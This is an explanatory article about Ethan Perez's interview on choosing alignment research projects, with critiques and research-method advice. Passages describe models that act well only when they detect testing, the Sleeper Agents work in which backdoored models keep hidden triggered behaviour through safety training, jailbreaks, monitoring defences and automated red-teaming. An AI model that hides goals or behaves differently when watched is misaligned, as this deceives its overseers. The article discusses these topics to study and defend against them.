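# Ethan Perez's interview "How I select alignment research projects"

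## The interview and the question it answers

*How I select alignment research projects* is the transcript of a video interview with Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, about how he decides what to work on. He works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems much more capable than today's. Perez posted the text on 10 April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety community publishes, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. He calls the transcript "slightly cleaned up", and it still reads like speech, with rough numbers and answers that he often qualifies halfway through. Perez gives the advice, while Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni mostly ask questions, challenge him and restate what they have heard.

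### The speakers and the two programmes

Perez joined Anthropic in 2022. According to 80,000 Hours' profile *Ethan Perez*, he has a doctorate in computer science from New York University, with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. At the time of the interview his team worked on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to make them misbehave. The best-known are "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. He also supervised researchers outside the company through two programmes, MATS and the Astra Fellowship. Sleight, one of his Astra fellows, also worked on robustness. Balesni worked at Apollo Research, where he built tests for scheming, meaning whether a model can plan to do something bad later on. He was spending a month at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, looking for ideas for Apollo's next projects, so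 he had a practical reason to ask.

Perez still leads a team at Anthropic. MATS's profile *Ethan Perez* lists the team's subjects as adversarial robustness, AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it works against its overseers) and other safety research. Sleight joined the staff of Constellation and writes in *Hi, I'm Henry!* that he managed the Anthropic Fellows Program there. Balesni moved to OpenAI, which dismissed him and two colleagues in a dispute that became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they followed the company's norms at the time.

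MATS, which Perez calls by its older name, SERI MATS, pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. According to *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. By 2026, MATS counted more than 500 researchers and over 100 mentors since late 2021, and it lists Apollo Research among the organisations its alumni helped found. The main programme is now full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to *Autumn 2026*, and fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

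Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship. The first cohort, about 20 people, started in Berkeley on 8 January 2024 and finished in April. Sleight speaks as a current fellow, so the recording must come from those months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describes the 2026 version as a five-month programme with a stipend of $8,400 a month and, for those doing experiments, roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, though the fellowship recruits people who already want such a job.

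### Why choosing a project is hard

Most machine-learning researchers can show progress by raising a benchmark score, but an alignment researcher also has to argue that the score is relevant to the problem. A newcomer can run a clean experiment, get a clear result and still not know whether it matters. This is because the failures that worry the field most belong to systems that nobody has built yet, and experiments can only use existing ones. A safety method that works on a current model could stop working on a stronger one. Perez gives the example of a model that can tell when it is being tested, whose good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when deployed to real users.

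Asking an expert how to choose a first project helps less than one would hope, because the experts disagree. In the comments under the transcript, Perez concedes that his approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, though less so among researchers who work on language models. He suspects the disagreement is partly about whether the field lacks good ideas or has decent ideas that too few people are carrying out. If it lacks ideas, a beginner should think hard before working with a model, and if it lacks people, a beginner should pick an existing idea and start on it. Serious people hold each view, so a newcomer's first project depends a good deal on whom they happen to ask.

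A MATS fellow who picks a bad topic also has less time to recover, perhaps two months, compared with the years a doctoral student has left after losing a term. Mentors help fellows work out their directions, and MATS gives fellows more independence as the weeks go by. But someone still has to decide which of several plausible ideas gets the twelve weeks, and fellows will eventually have to decide without a mentor.

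### What an experiment on a language model involves

Perez's advice to try things early depends on experiments taking little time and computing power. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to respond to requests. The simplest experiment is to send the model a message and read the reply. Perez says he woke up one day with an idea for a question that might reveal something about a model's situational awareness, and typed the question in. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training or being tested. A few replies prove very little, but they can show within minutes whether there is anything worth measuring.

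To measure it, a researcher writes a short program that sends hundreds of versions of the question to the model over the internet and counts the answers. The researcher can also add instructions or a few worked examples to the prompt, the text that the model receives, and neither step changes the model itself.

In fine-tuning, the researcher collects examples of the behaviour they want and trains the model further on them, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its output. This used to take a fair amount of engineering. By the time of the interview, OpenAI offered a service that did it with a single function call and sensible default settings, and Perez speaks of doing a fine-tuning run in an hour in Colab, a tool for running code in a web browser.

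RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a more complex method. People first compare or rate a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgments to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Each stage can go wrong separately, and Perez considers RLHF very tricky to implement well. Alignment researchers use RLHF as a tool. They also study it, because developers rely on it to make their models behave and because an answer that people rate highly may still be false or harmful.

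Two more terms recur throughout the interview. An evaluation, or "eval", is a set of test questions or tasks that measures how a model behaves. Balesni's tests for scheming were evaluations, and so was a project in which Perez checked whether models would state that they seek power. (A model that states this might never act on it, and a model that denies it might. Perez wanted only a rough sense of what models were doing.)

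A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. Perez's team had just finished a well-known example, the "sleeper agents" paper. The researchers made models with hidden goals or backdoors, where a backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. They then applied the standard safety methods, including RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Perez reports that the flaw survived in some cases. This design gets around part of the problem with future systems, because researchers don't have to wait for a dangerous model to appear. It leaves open whether a deliberate flaw resembles one that would arise by itself.

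### Two neighbouring pieces of advice

On 29 February 2024, six weeks before the interview appeared, Perez posted a long guide, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. It covers how to carry out a project once it has been chosen, including which version of an experiment to try first, how to keep results coming, and how to work with a supervisor. Perez says in the guide that he is not discussing project selection, which he considers important but separate. The interview covers that topic, and the two texts are best read together.

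Choosing a project and carrying it out overlap more than Perez suggests. In the *Tips* he advises people starting a project to ask colleagues which problems are important and tractable, and to run quick experiments on several ideas to see which deserve more time. Both are ways of selecting a project. The overlap follows from his method, since a researcher who chooses projects by testing them needs the same skills to choose a project as to carry it out.

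For contrast there is an older and much shorter text. In January 2023 a post called *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* set down what Dane Sherburn had learned about the matter as a MATS scholar. Sherburn puts these questions to a possible project:

1. Is there a believable story in which it reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, or better, a rough numerical estimate of by how much?
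2. Can I explain the research question in a few sentences?
3. Could any of the possible results change my mind, or do I already know what I will find?
4. Could my mentor give useful guidance on it, and if not, could I find someone who would?
5. Will I get feedback within the first day or week, or only after months?
6. How fast can I run experiments? Could I use an existing model as it is, without fine-tuning, and go 10 to 100 times faster?
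7. What data, models, computing power and money does it need, and how likely am I to get them?
8. Does it excite me?
9. Does it fit into the time I am willing to give it?
10. Could it do harm, for example by making AI systems more capable?
11. How easily could I leave it if it fails or something better comes along?

Much of this resembles Perez's advice. He also wants fast feedback and cheap experiments, and thinks about how to get out of a project that isn't making progress. They differ on the first question. A researcher can answer most of the others by looking at the project and at their own diary. To answer the first, they need a view of how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and what would make that less likely. Newcomers don't have such a view, and experts disagree about what it should be.

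The attempt to put a number on it shows how hard this is. Sherburn's unit is the microdoom, a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe. Under *11 heuristics*, a commenter doubted that one person's project would ever come to more than one microdoom, and recalled an estimate that it would be worth spending about $100 million to lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. That makes each microdoom worth around $1 million, which is a lot to expect from a beginner's summer project. The commenter proposed counting in nanodooms, or billionths. Even one nanodoom is worth having, since with about eight billion people alive it corresponds to eight lives saved on average. The arithmetic is fine, but a newcomer can't use it to find out whether their own project is worth one nanodoom, a thousand, or none. Another reader asked for an example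 of a believable story, which seems a fair request.

Perez doesn't dispute that a project needs such a story, which people in the field call its theory of change, but he doesn't think it always has to be ready at the start. He tells Balesni that for some of his projects he works it out along the way, and that if the direction turns out to be unimportant, he has often lost no more than a day, sometimes only a couple of hours. He calls this working bottom-up, from a promising result towards its use, as opposed to top-down, from a problem towards an approach.

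At the end of the interview, Sleight asks what one thing listeners should take away. Perez answers that the bottom-up approach is probably underrated in much of alignment research. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, with the community's encouragement. Much of what they read is criticism of other people's research directions, which can leave them feeling that an idea isn't worth working on and that they need another month, or three, to figure out what to do. He suggests they instead take an idea that seems plausible, run an experiment that fits into an hour, and talk to people about how to make the work more relevant while the results come in. He adds that listeners should consider whether this applies to them, and asks only that more people do it "on the margin".

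## Starting from a problem or from a promising result

Perez recommends the bottom-up approach but uses both. When Sleight asks him how he split the last six months between them, Perez can't give a figure, because a single project often switches back and forth.

Top-down selection starts from a problem. The researcher decides which failure needs preventing, asks what would make progress on it, and then picks an approach and runs experiments. The theory of change comes first, so before writing any code the researcher can explain why success would matter, but they don't know whether anything will work.

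Bottom-up selection starts from a technique that seems to be working or a result that looks interesting. At first, Perez has only a rough idea of how it relates to the risks he cares about. He pursues it for about a day, writes up the experiments with their motivation and an argument for their relevance, and shares the document with people inside and outside Anthropic. He uses their comments to decide whether to continue, so he works out the theory of change during the project, partly with their help.

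People on the Alignment Forum call these two directions back-chaining (working back from the goal to a first step) and forward-chaining (working from what is at hand towards a goal).

Perez runs the experiment before discussing the project with a colleague because a project's value often depends on its details. A colleague can't say much in the abstract about whether tests of situational awareness are an important direction, but if Perez brings a question and some surprising answers from a model, the colleague can say what people could and couldn't learn from those answers.

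### Four projects

The situational-awareness project is Perez's most purely bottom-up example. He had read a little about why people cared whether a model knows it is being tested, but he hadn't ranked the subject against other alignment problems or spent half a day reading about it first. He put his question to the models and saw something interesting, which gave him a place to start. He calls it a mini project and doesn't mention any larger result from it.

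Learning from language feedback went further. The comparisons and ratings used in RLHF convey very little about what is wrong with an answer, while a written comment conveys much more. Perez spent a day or two checking whether a language model could use such comments when they appeared in its prompt. It seemed able to, which motivated a training method built on the same ability, and then a paper. This was around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, when few alignment researchers worked on language models and many useful results were easy to get because nobody had tried yet.

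Perez chose adversarial robustness as a topic first, because he expected that models would soon be capable enough for a successful jailbreak to do serious harm, so somebody had to solve the problem. He had no such argument for a particular method, so his team let early results guide the choice between training the model itself to resist jailbreaks, adding a monitor that watches it in use, and looking for warning signs in its internal workings. Balesni says he would call this top-down, since the topic is top-down and only the methods are bottom-up. That seems right, and this mixture is probably the most common in practice. In early 2025 Anthropic published a monitoring defence in which separate models screen what users send and what the main model writes, and that May it began using such screening on a new flagship model. Perez's team is still working on robustness, which suggests the problem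 remains open.

*Sleeper Agents* is the most top-down of the four. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the project with Perez, spent a week thinking about what kinds of model organism the team should demonstrate. He had to decide which demonstration would be scientifically interesting, and an experiment couldn't have settled that. Deliberately flawed models have since become their own line of research. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and had several teams try to discover it, as practice for auditing models with unintended flaws.

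Perez remembers all four projects as worth doing. They show how he chooses, but not how often a day of following his intuition produces nothing useful, or how many good problems he never looked at because nothing gave quick results.

### When each way pays

Perez says the bottom-up approach suits work where experiments are quick and informative, and subjects that people have long discussed without testing. He thinks much of alignment research is in this untested state, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to turn the ideas into experiments. A researcher who can do that doesn't need an original view of what matters, because other people have already argued that the subject is important.

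Sleight suspects that this only works for someone with good intuitions about alignment. Perez replies that his own aren't particularly strong and that he is less opinionated than most, though he knows roughly which areas people consider relevant. Being at Anthropic also helps, because the people around him are drawn to certain kinds of problems and he becomes interested in them too. On this account, the judgment comes from a researcher's colleagues more than from the researcher, so a newcomer without such colleagues has to get it elsewhere, usually from a mentor.

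Researchers can also be opportunistic when new models come out. When GPT-4 appeared, or when models first handled images or ran code, there were many things nobody had tried, and Perez tells all his collaborators to play with such abilities as they arrive. He thinks each clearly more capable generation brings a new set of easy projects, whereas Balesni had suggested that bottom-up work belonged to the early, calmer days of the field.

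Perez would recommend more reading to someone working on the robustness of image models, because researchers have studied that problem for years. Early on, he would spend a month reading before choosing a project. He then decided that most of the literature had little to do with alignment and largely stopped reading it. Later he found that he could directly use the literature on robustness, and to some extent on backdoors, and he now thinks how much to read depends on the topic. Before entering a new area, he would do some quick, critical reading and go back to experiments if a day of it turned up nothing relevant.

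Conceptual work is a poor fit too. In AI control and model organisms, the hard part may be deciding what to show, as it was for Hubinger. For a demonstration meant to influence policymakers, Perez would ask people in close touch with them. For an entirely new technique, such as activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals as it runs, he would also think harder at the start about what problem it solves. But he adds that even with a new technique, one could say "guiding model behaviour seems important", run a quick experiment, and talk to people afterwards.

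The last condition is time, because under what Perez calls responsible scaling plans, a company has to solve certain safety problems before it builds more capable models. Some problems are then more urgent than others, and a researcher who picks whatever looks promising this week may neglect the next urgent one. Perez gives this as a reason for his own move towards top-down work on robustness.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

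The sharpest criticism came in a comment under the transcript. The commenter apologised to Perez for being unkind, but said they would not have pointed to him as a model of good project choice. They described his method as forward-chaining "from what seems quick and easy" while paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected this method to produce publications and get people talking but to have almost no counterfactual impact, meaning that little would have been different without the projects. In their view, somebody else would have done something similar, and the results wouldn't change how anyone thinks about AI or builds it.

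This is unfair as a summary of the interview because it leaves out the top-down half, but it has some force as a criticism of the bottom-up half. Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* draws a similar distinction between goal-driven and idea-driven research, and recommends the goal-driven kind to most people. Researchers read the same literature and arrive at similar ideas, so idea-driven work runs a high risk of duplicating someone else's. Perez's ideas come more from playing with models than from reading, but that may not protect him, because thousands of people start playing with a new model the day it is released.

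Perez does try to avoid duplication. If another group is working on something similar, he recommends talking to them for half an hour to find out what their angle is. He expects that the two problems will almost always differ somewhat. If they don't, and the other group has made progress, he would join them or move to another area. He says he is pleased when somebody else takes on a good idea, because he can then do something different. This approach helps him avoid duplicating projects that others have already begun, but not the ones they would have begun six months later, which are what the commenter had in mind.

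Perez answered on 12 April 2024, two days after posting the transcript. He wrote that people who don't like his research shouldn't listen to his advice on selecting projects. He added that he is also enthusiastic about back-chaining and gave *Sleeper Agents* as an example of it. His own approach is based on the view that too few people are carrying out decent ideas. If so, someone who works quickly and well can, for instance, double the amount of good work on a research agenda. He says his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve.

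Perez refers to an essay by Dettmers (2017) on credit in deep learning to explain when ideas matter more than execution. Dettmers uses thought experiments to ask who deserves credit for an idea's eventual effect, rather than for having the idea first. Someone who has every idea in the field but can neither communicate nor implement them gets no credit, because nothing comes of the ideas. If a perfect communicator and a perfect implementer join this person, each of the three is useless without the other two, so Dettmers gives each a third of the credit.

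When the numbers are unequal, the people making the scarcest of the three contributions each get the largest share. If one person supplies all the ideas, 1,000 communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the first gets 1/3 and the others get 1/3,000 each.

For example, if an alignment agenda has ten people producing ideas and two running experiments, each person producing ideas gets 1/30 of the credit and each experimenter gets 1/6. A newcomer would get 1/9 by joining the experimenters and 1/33 by joining the people producing ideas. On these invented numbers, the newcomer should run experiments, but if the group sizes were reversed, they should work on ideas.

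Using this to choose a project has two problems. First, an equal share of the credit is an average, but the newcomer wants to know how much would change if they stayed away. The third experimenter might add a lot, or might only repeat what the other two were about to do. Second, each share is a share of whatever the agenda achieves, so if the agenda achieves nothing, 1/9 of it is worth no more than 1/33. The essay therefore helps people who already agree that an agenda is good, but it can't do much for Perez and his critic, who disagree about that.

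A newcomer's sense of what is scarce may be unreliable. *Touch reality as soon as possible*, an advice post for machine-learning researchers, lists a feeling that ideas are scarce as one reason new researchers put off their first experiments. It credits the observation to John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who also wrote the best-known attack on easy projects.

### Searching where the light is

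Wentworth (2024) makes that attack in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which extends the commenter's complaint to most of the field. He opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival might depend on them.

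His main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people rely on could have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard but makes no progress, so she leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. After this happens a few hundred times, the field consists of people like Bob.

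Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of a problem, doesn't see how to approach it, and within seconds turns to something easier, which she justifies later. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD, who he thinks can start to make progress on the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

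The selection effect is plausible, and the bottom-up method seems likely to strengthen it. A researcher who continues with whatever shows results in a day will end up working on problems that give quick results. But the story of Alice and Bob would go the same way even if debate were exactly what the world needed, as Wentworth concedes in a parenthesis. He starts from the premise that the easy work is also the wrong work, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

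In the comments, Leo Gao accepted much of the description but rejected the conclusion. He argued that most work in any field is bad, and that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on that problem. His example was AI, where experts on language objected for years that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so brought nobody closer to real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out. The objection was reasonable, since the networks did have those weaknesses, but making them bigger turned out to be the way forward. Wentworth answered that he was less concerned about the amount of bad work than about the most successful work being bad. He proposed asking whether a result would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, with all the changes that might bring.

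They then discussed particular lines of work, which was more useful. Wentworth conceded that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Gao suggested four more, including model organisms and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do). Wentworth thought all four were basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans, at least in any version he had seen, though he thought demonstrations of alarming behaviour might help politically.

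This matters for Perez because *Sleeper Agents* is a model organism that he chose top-down. Starting from a problem would not be enough to satisfy Wentworth if it was the wrong problem. Much of the apparent disagreement about forward- and back-chaining is about which problem the research should ultimately solve. Someone who thinks today's models already show early forms of the dangerous failures will see a day's experiment as work on the real problem, while someone who expects the decisive failures only in far more capable systems will think it studies what is easy to study instead of what matters.

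Other commenters doubted that researchers flinch in the way Wentworth describes. One estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. They added that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince these researchers that their agendas were doomed, and they were pretty sure he couldn't. A commenter closer to Wentworth's side thought that looking under one streetlight after another would eventually solve the real problems, but far too slowly. Perez's view is close to this one, since he too thinks a deadline is a reason to start from the problem.

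Later reviewers of the post also split. One scored it −4 and defended much of the supposed streetlighting as correct prioritisation by tractability. Another gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but objected that Wentworth assumes back-chaining throughout. This reviewer thinks people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste if these are well developed, which is a demanding condition for beginners.

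### Three scholars look for the most important problem

Wentworth also mentored beginners. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three of them, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describe their first three weeks with him in the second round of MATS, when they set out to find the most important problem in alignment. Each wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows down to the problems that make it hard, then to the problems that make those hard, and so on. They then merged the three trees and looked for problems that kept recurring.

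A recurring problem was that nobody had a precise definition of concepts such as agency or optimisation. So the three planned a general method for turning intuitive concepts into mathematics, which they would test on toy examples such as roundness. Wentworth called it the best project he had heard yet. (According to a coded footnote, it was among the first he had looked at, and the others were even worse.) After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, the three concluded that the project was no good.

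Their second idea was a better version of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment, and they didn't have one. The third idea began with the observation that training actual language models by reinforcement learning seems to make them act more like agents. They would look at which weights the training changed. A commenter doubted that they could tell a change in agency from the other changes, but this idea at least gave them something to measure.

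Garrett and colleagues blame the first two failures partly on weak contact with reality. They could test their definitions only by having people try the method, which would have made it hard to notice if they were going off course. They had also drawn their tree without consulting existing research, to avoid copying it, and so missed the obstacles that people had run into in practice. They now doubt that a beginner can identify the most important problem without doing research first. They advise researchers to collect a set of very important problems and work on whichever one they have a clever idea for.

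Three novices over three weeks are not much evidence against top-down selection, and the authors say their advice applies less to people with research experience. No experiment refuted the bad ideas. The second was abandoned after one conversation because of a plain question about its theory of change, whereas a day of good results might have kept it going for months.

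## Testing an idea quickly, and when to drop it

Perez tries to hear questions like Yudkowsky's within the first few days of a project, when he has put little work into it but already has some results to show.

### From a hunch to a decision

Suppose a researcher suspects that chatbots refuse dangerous requests more often when the requests look like part of a test. They first check whether somebody has already found this out. Perez writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that reading the title, abstract and first figure is usually enough for a paper on a related subject. He would read a paper on the same question from start to finish, but such papers are rare.

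A paper showing that models can recognise a test wouldn't count, since it doesn't show whether they behave differently in one. Perez writes that junior researchers, including his past self, tend to overestimate how close other people's work is to their own. If someone has already done the same work, the researcher can compare results and move on to a newer question. Perez expects overlap to become more common as the field grows. The field has grown a lot since 2024, so his reassurance is probably less applicable now.

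When the other group is also still drafting its plan, Perez asks himself whether he would enjoy working with them and whether their skills would help the project. If the two groups can't work together, perhaps because of time zones, he thinks one of them should take the idea, though he admits this can be a tricky conversation.

The researcher then spends a day on experiments. They write 50 risky requests and send each one to the model twice, once in plain words and once made to look like a test. If the model refuses 18 of the plain requests and 30 of the test-like ones, the researcher has a result to write up.

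The two-page write-up describes the problem and why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments. In this example, the problem is that safety tests may make models look better behaved than they are. A possible solution is to rewrite the tests to resemble ordinary use, and the experiments would compare refusals before and after the rewriting. Perez sends write-ups like this to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who know the practical details.

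Perez asks them whether success would matter. The most useful comment at this stage is often that even an extremely successful project wouldn't be that important. He says he has learned a lot from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff are good at making this criticism. In the example, a critic might point out that a company can test its model on real conversations and doesn't need better imitations. He also asks whether the work is feasible. Someone who has tried something similar might warn that rewriting a request also changes how dangerous it sounds, which would spoil the comparison. Perez uses these comments to decide whether to continue.

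### How far critics agree

This procedure relies on the critics' judgment, but there is some evidence that researchers often disagree about which proposals are better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. When two of them compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

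The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall, this didn't help, and agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgment after the discussion.

Most of these proposals had survived several rounds of selection, so many pairs were probably close in quality. When a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, agreement was 83%, but there were fewer than 20 such comparisons. Critics may well agree more about a fatal flaw than about which of two decent ideas is better. Still, one respected person's dislike of a project isn't enough reason for a newcomer to drop it.

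The reasons behind a verdict are more useful than the verdict itself. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to misreading the proposal and 9% to not knowing about earlier work, both of which are easy to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment can often settle these. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which an experiment can't resolve.

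### Warning signs

Perez worries when an experiment loop takes longer than a day, because he can no longer start a run in the evening and see the result the next morning, and he worries more when it takes longer than a week. He is equally wary of spending a month building or learning before the first experiment can run. A twelve-week fellowship has room for about 60 rounds of a one-day loop but only 12 of a one-week loop, and a month of preparation takes up a third of the fellowship.

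When Perez sees one of these signs, he looks for a simpler experiment that would give a similar signal. Sometimes there isn't one, but the idea is good enough to be worth the effort. His example is RLHF, which he guesses took competent people at OpenAI many months of full-time work to get going. He doesn't explain how anyone could have recognised RLHF as an exception beforehand, and most people with a slow project will be tempted to think theirs is one too.

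### Why the riskiest quick step comes first

The principle behind all this is to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". It comes from Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), which Perez recommends in the *Tips*. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before working this way. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

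Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever part of a project is most informative for the time it takes. He used to do the easy parts first. Then he would hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the whole plan unworkable, and he would have to throw the easy work away. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, since a part may seem hard only because it takes long.

Suppose a project works only if two steps both succeed, so the researcher stops as soon as one fails. Step A takes 1 day and succeeds half the time, while step B takes 20 days and succeeds 90% of the time.

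- A first: 1 day, plus 20 more in the half of cases where A succeeds, which is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 days on average.
- B first: 20 days, plus 1 more in the 90% of cases where B succeeds, which is 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9 days on average.

The project has a 45% chance of working whether A or B comes first. Counting the failed attempts, each success takes an average of about 24 days of work if A comes first (11 / 0.45) and about 46 days if B does.

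More generally, a researcher should divide each step's chance of failure by the days it takes, and start with the step that has the highest ratio. That gives 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 for A and 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 for B. The same ratio works for any number of steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the expected time spent on the others. Steinhardt writes that with more than two steps one would have to compare every possible order, but this isn't necessary.

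This calculation assumes that a step can fail only at its end. Steinhardt also gives a version in which a step can fail at any time, which can reverse the order in close cases. He compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a 4-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The short task should come first if failures appear only at the end, but the long one should come first, by a small margin, if they can appear at any time. He admits that nobody can estimate such numbers well. Imprecise estimates hardly matter for A and B, since their ratios differ by a factor of 100.

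It is even better to learn whether B will work without doing all of it, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. If B is preparing a large dataset, the researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Steinhardt advises de-risking every part of a project as much as possible before carrying out any of it.

The same arithmetic applies to checking whether a project would matter. A half-hour conversation with a one-in-three chance of showing that it wouldn't is a much better first step than a day of experiments that fails half the time. Perez often experiments first anyway, because he thinks colleagues can't judge a vague idea. So the right order depends on whether the idea is already specific enough to criticise.

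Steinhardt also warns in his essay that a failed experiment is weak evidence by itself, since the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to carry out the approach. He wants to know why it failed before he rules the approach out. If a day of prompting turns up nothing, the idea may be wrong or the prompts may just have been poor, so someone who moves on as quickly as Perez will sometimes abandon a good idea.

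### From chatting to reinforcement learning

In the *Tips*, Perez turns the principle into an order of methods. He tells readers to try an idea in this order and to skip a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Chat with several models. Send 10 to 100 messages, and rewrite the prompt to correct the mistakes that come up.
2. Add one to ten very good examples of the desired answer to the prompt by hand.
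3. Find a source of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a classifier or reward model picks the best.
5. Fine-tune the model on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, including RLHF, as a last resort, because the experiments take longer and the code is more complicated.

A researcher can work through much of this list without training anything. Best-of-N is especially useful to someone who thinks they need reinforcement learning, because it shows which answers the reward model scores highest. They can then spot a faulty reward model before writing the training code.

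Perez sets a limit of about 16 hours for experiments that a researcher runs often. The experiment runs overnight, and the researcher spends the day looking at the result, deciding what to run next and building it. He suggests staying under the limit by using a smaller model, shortening the prompt, or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a whole dataset. These shortcuts make a result less certain, which is usually acceptable in a first look.

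### When to drop a project

Sleight asks when to drop a project. Perez answers that the projects that waste the most time are often those going moderately well. They make some progress and several things look promising, but no result clearly shows that the approach works. A researcher on such a project can truthfully say that another month would be useful.

When deciding whether to drop a project, Perez compares it with the best alternative instead of with doing nothing. He keeps a few alternatives in mind while he works so that he can make this comparison. This also makes it emotionally easier to leave, since he is moving to something he is more excited about and doesn't have to declare the old project a failure.

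Keeping an alternative alive needn't take much time. A researcher can talk to people about other directions and write a two-page version of one that interests them. If it still looks good, they can pause the current project for a week, test the new idea, and then decide. (Perez advises most junior researchers against running two projects at once.)

Comparing the two projects is hard because the researcher knows the old one's problems but hasn't yet run into the new one's. The researcher has also already done the upfront work for the old project, and switching would mean doing it for the new one. A week of testing should reveal some of the new project's problems, which is a good reason not to switch based on the two pages alone.

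### Two projects that changed direction

Perez switched in this way in 2022, during his model-written evaluations project, which tested whether models would state that they seek power. At first he wrote some questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers then wrote many more. Each round took about a week and a lot of back and forth, because the questions were harder to write than he had expected. He spent about 20% of his time on the project while concentrating on something else.

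He came to feel that a language model should be able to write the evaluations. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get models to do it over the weekend, and by the end of the weekend he had a good number that worked. The approach could produce hundreds. His main project had some results too, but the new results were so much more promising that he didn't have to think about which project to continue.

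The other case dates from his internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he worked with Geoffrey Irving. They wanted a set of hard questions whose answers nobody knew, as a testbed for scalable oversight. Perez searched through Google queries and found them mostly factual and dull. He tried increasingly complicated ways of filtering large datasets, until a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. She sent him some generated questions right after the meeting, he thought they were great, and the project changed direction that week.

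The project ended as *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper about finding a model's failures. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a third model, a classifier, flagged offensive replies. A one-line prompt asking for a list of questions to ask someone produced 500,000 questions. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive, giving 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test by hand.

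Perez and colleagues then tried more elaborate methods, moving from examples in the prompt to fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in much the same order as the *Tips* would later recommend. The most aggressive form of reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which worked very well. The one-line prompt would have been better for finding many different kinds of failure, and they could adapt it to a new behaviour in a few minutes.

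The original aim, a testbed for scalable oversight, was dropped during the project. Wentworth would probably count that against the method, since an easier problem had replaced a harder one. Perez might reply that tools for finding harmful behaviour were also needed. Perez chose both successes himself when Balesni asked about moments that changed a project's course. Like his four earlier examples, they illustrate the method but don't measure its success rate.

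### When agents run the experiments

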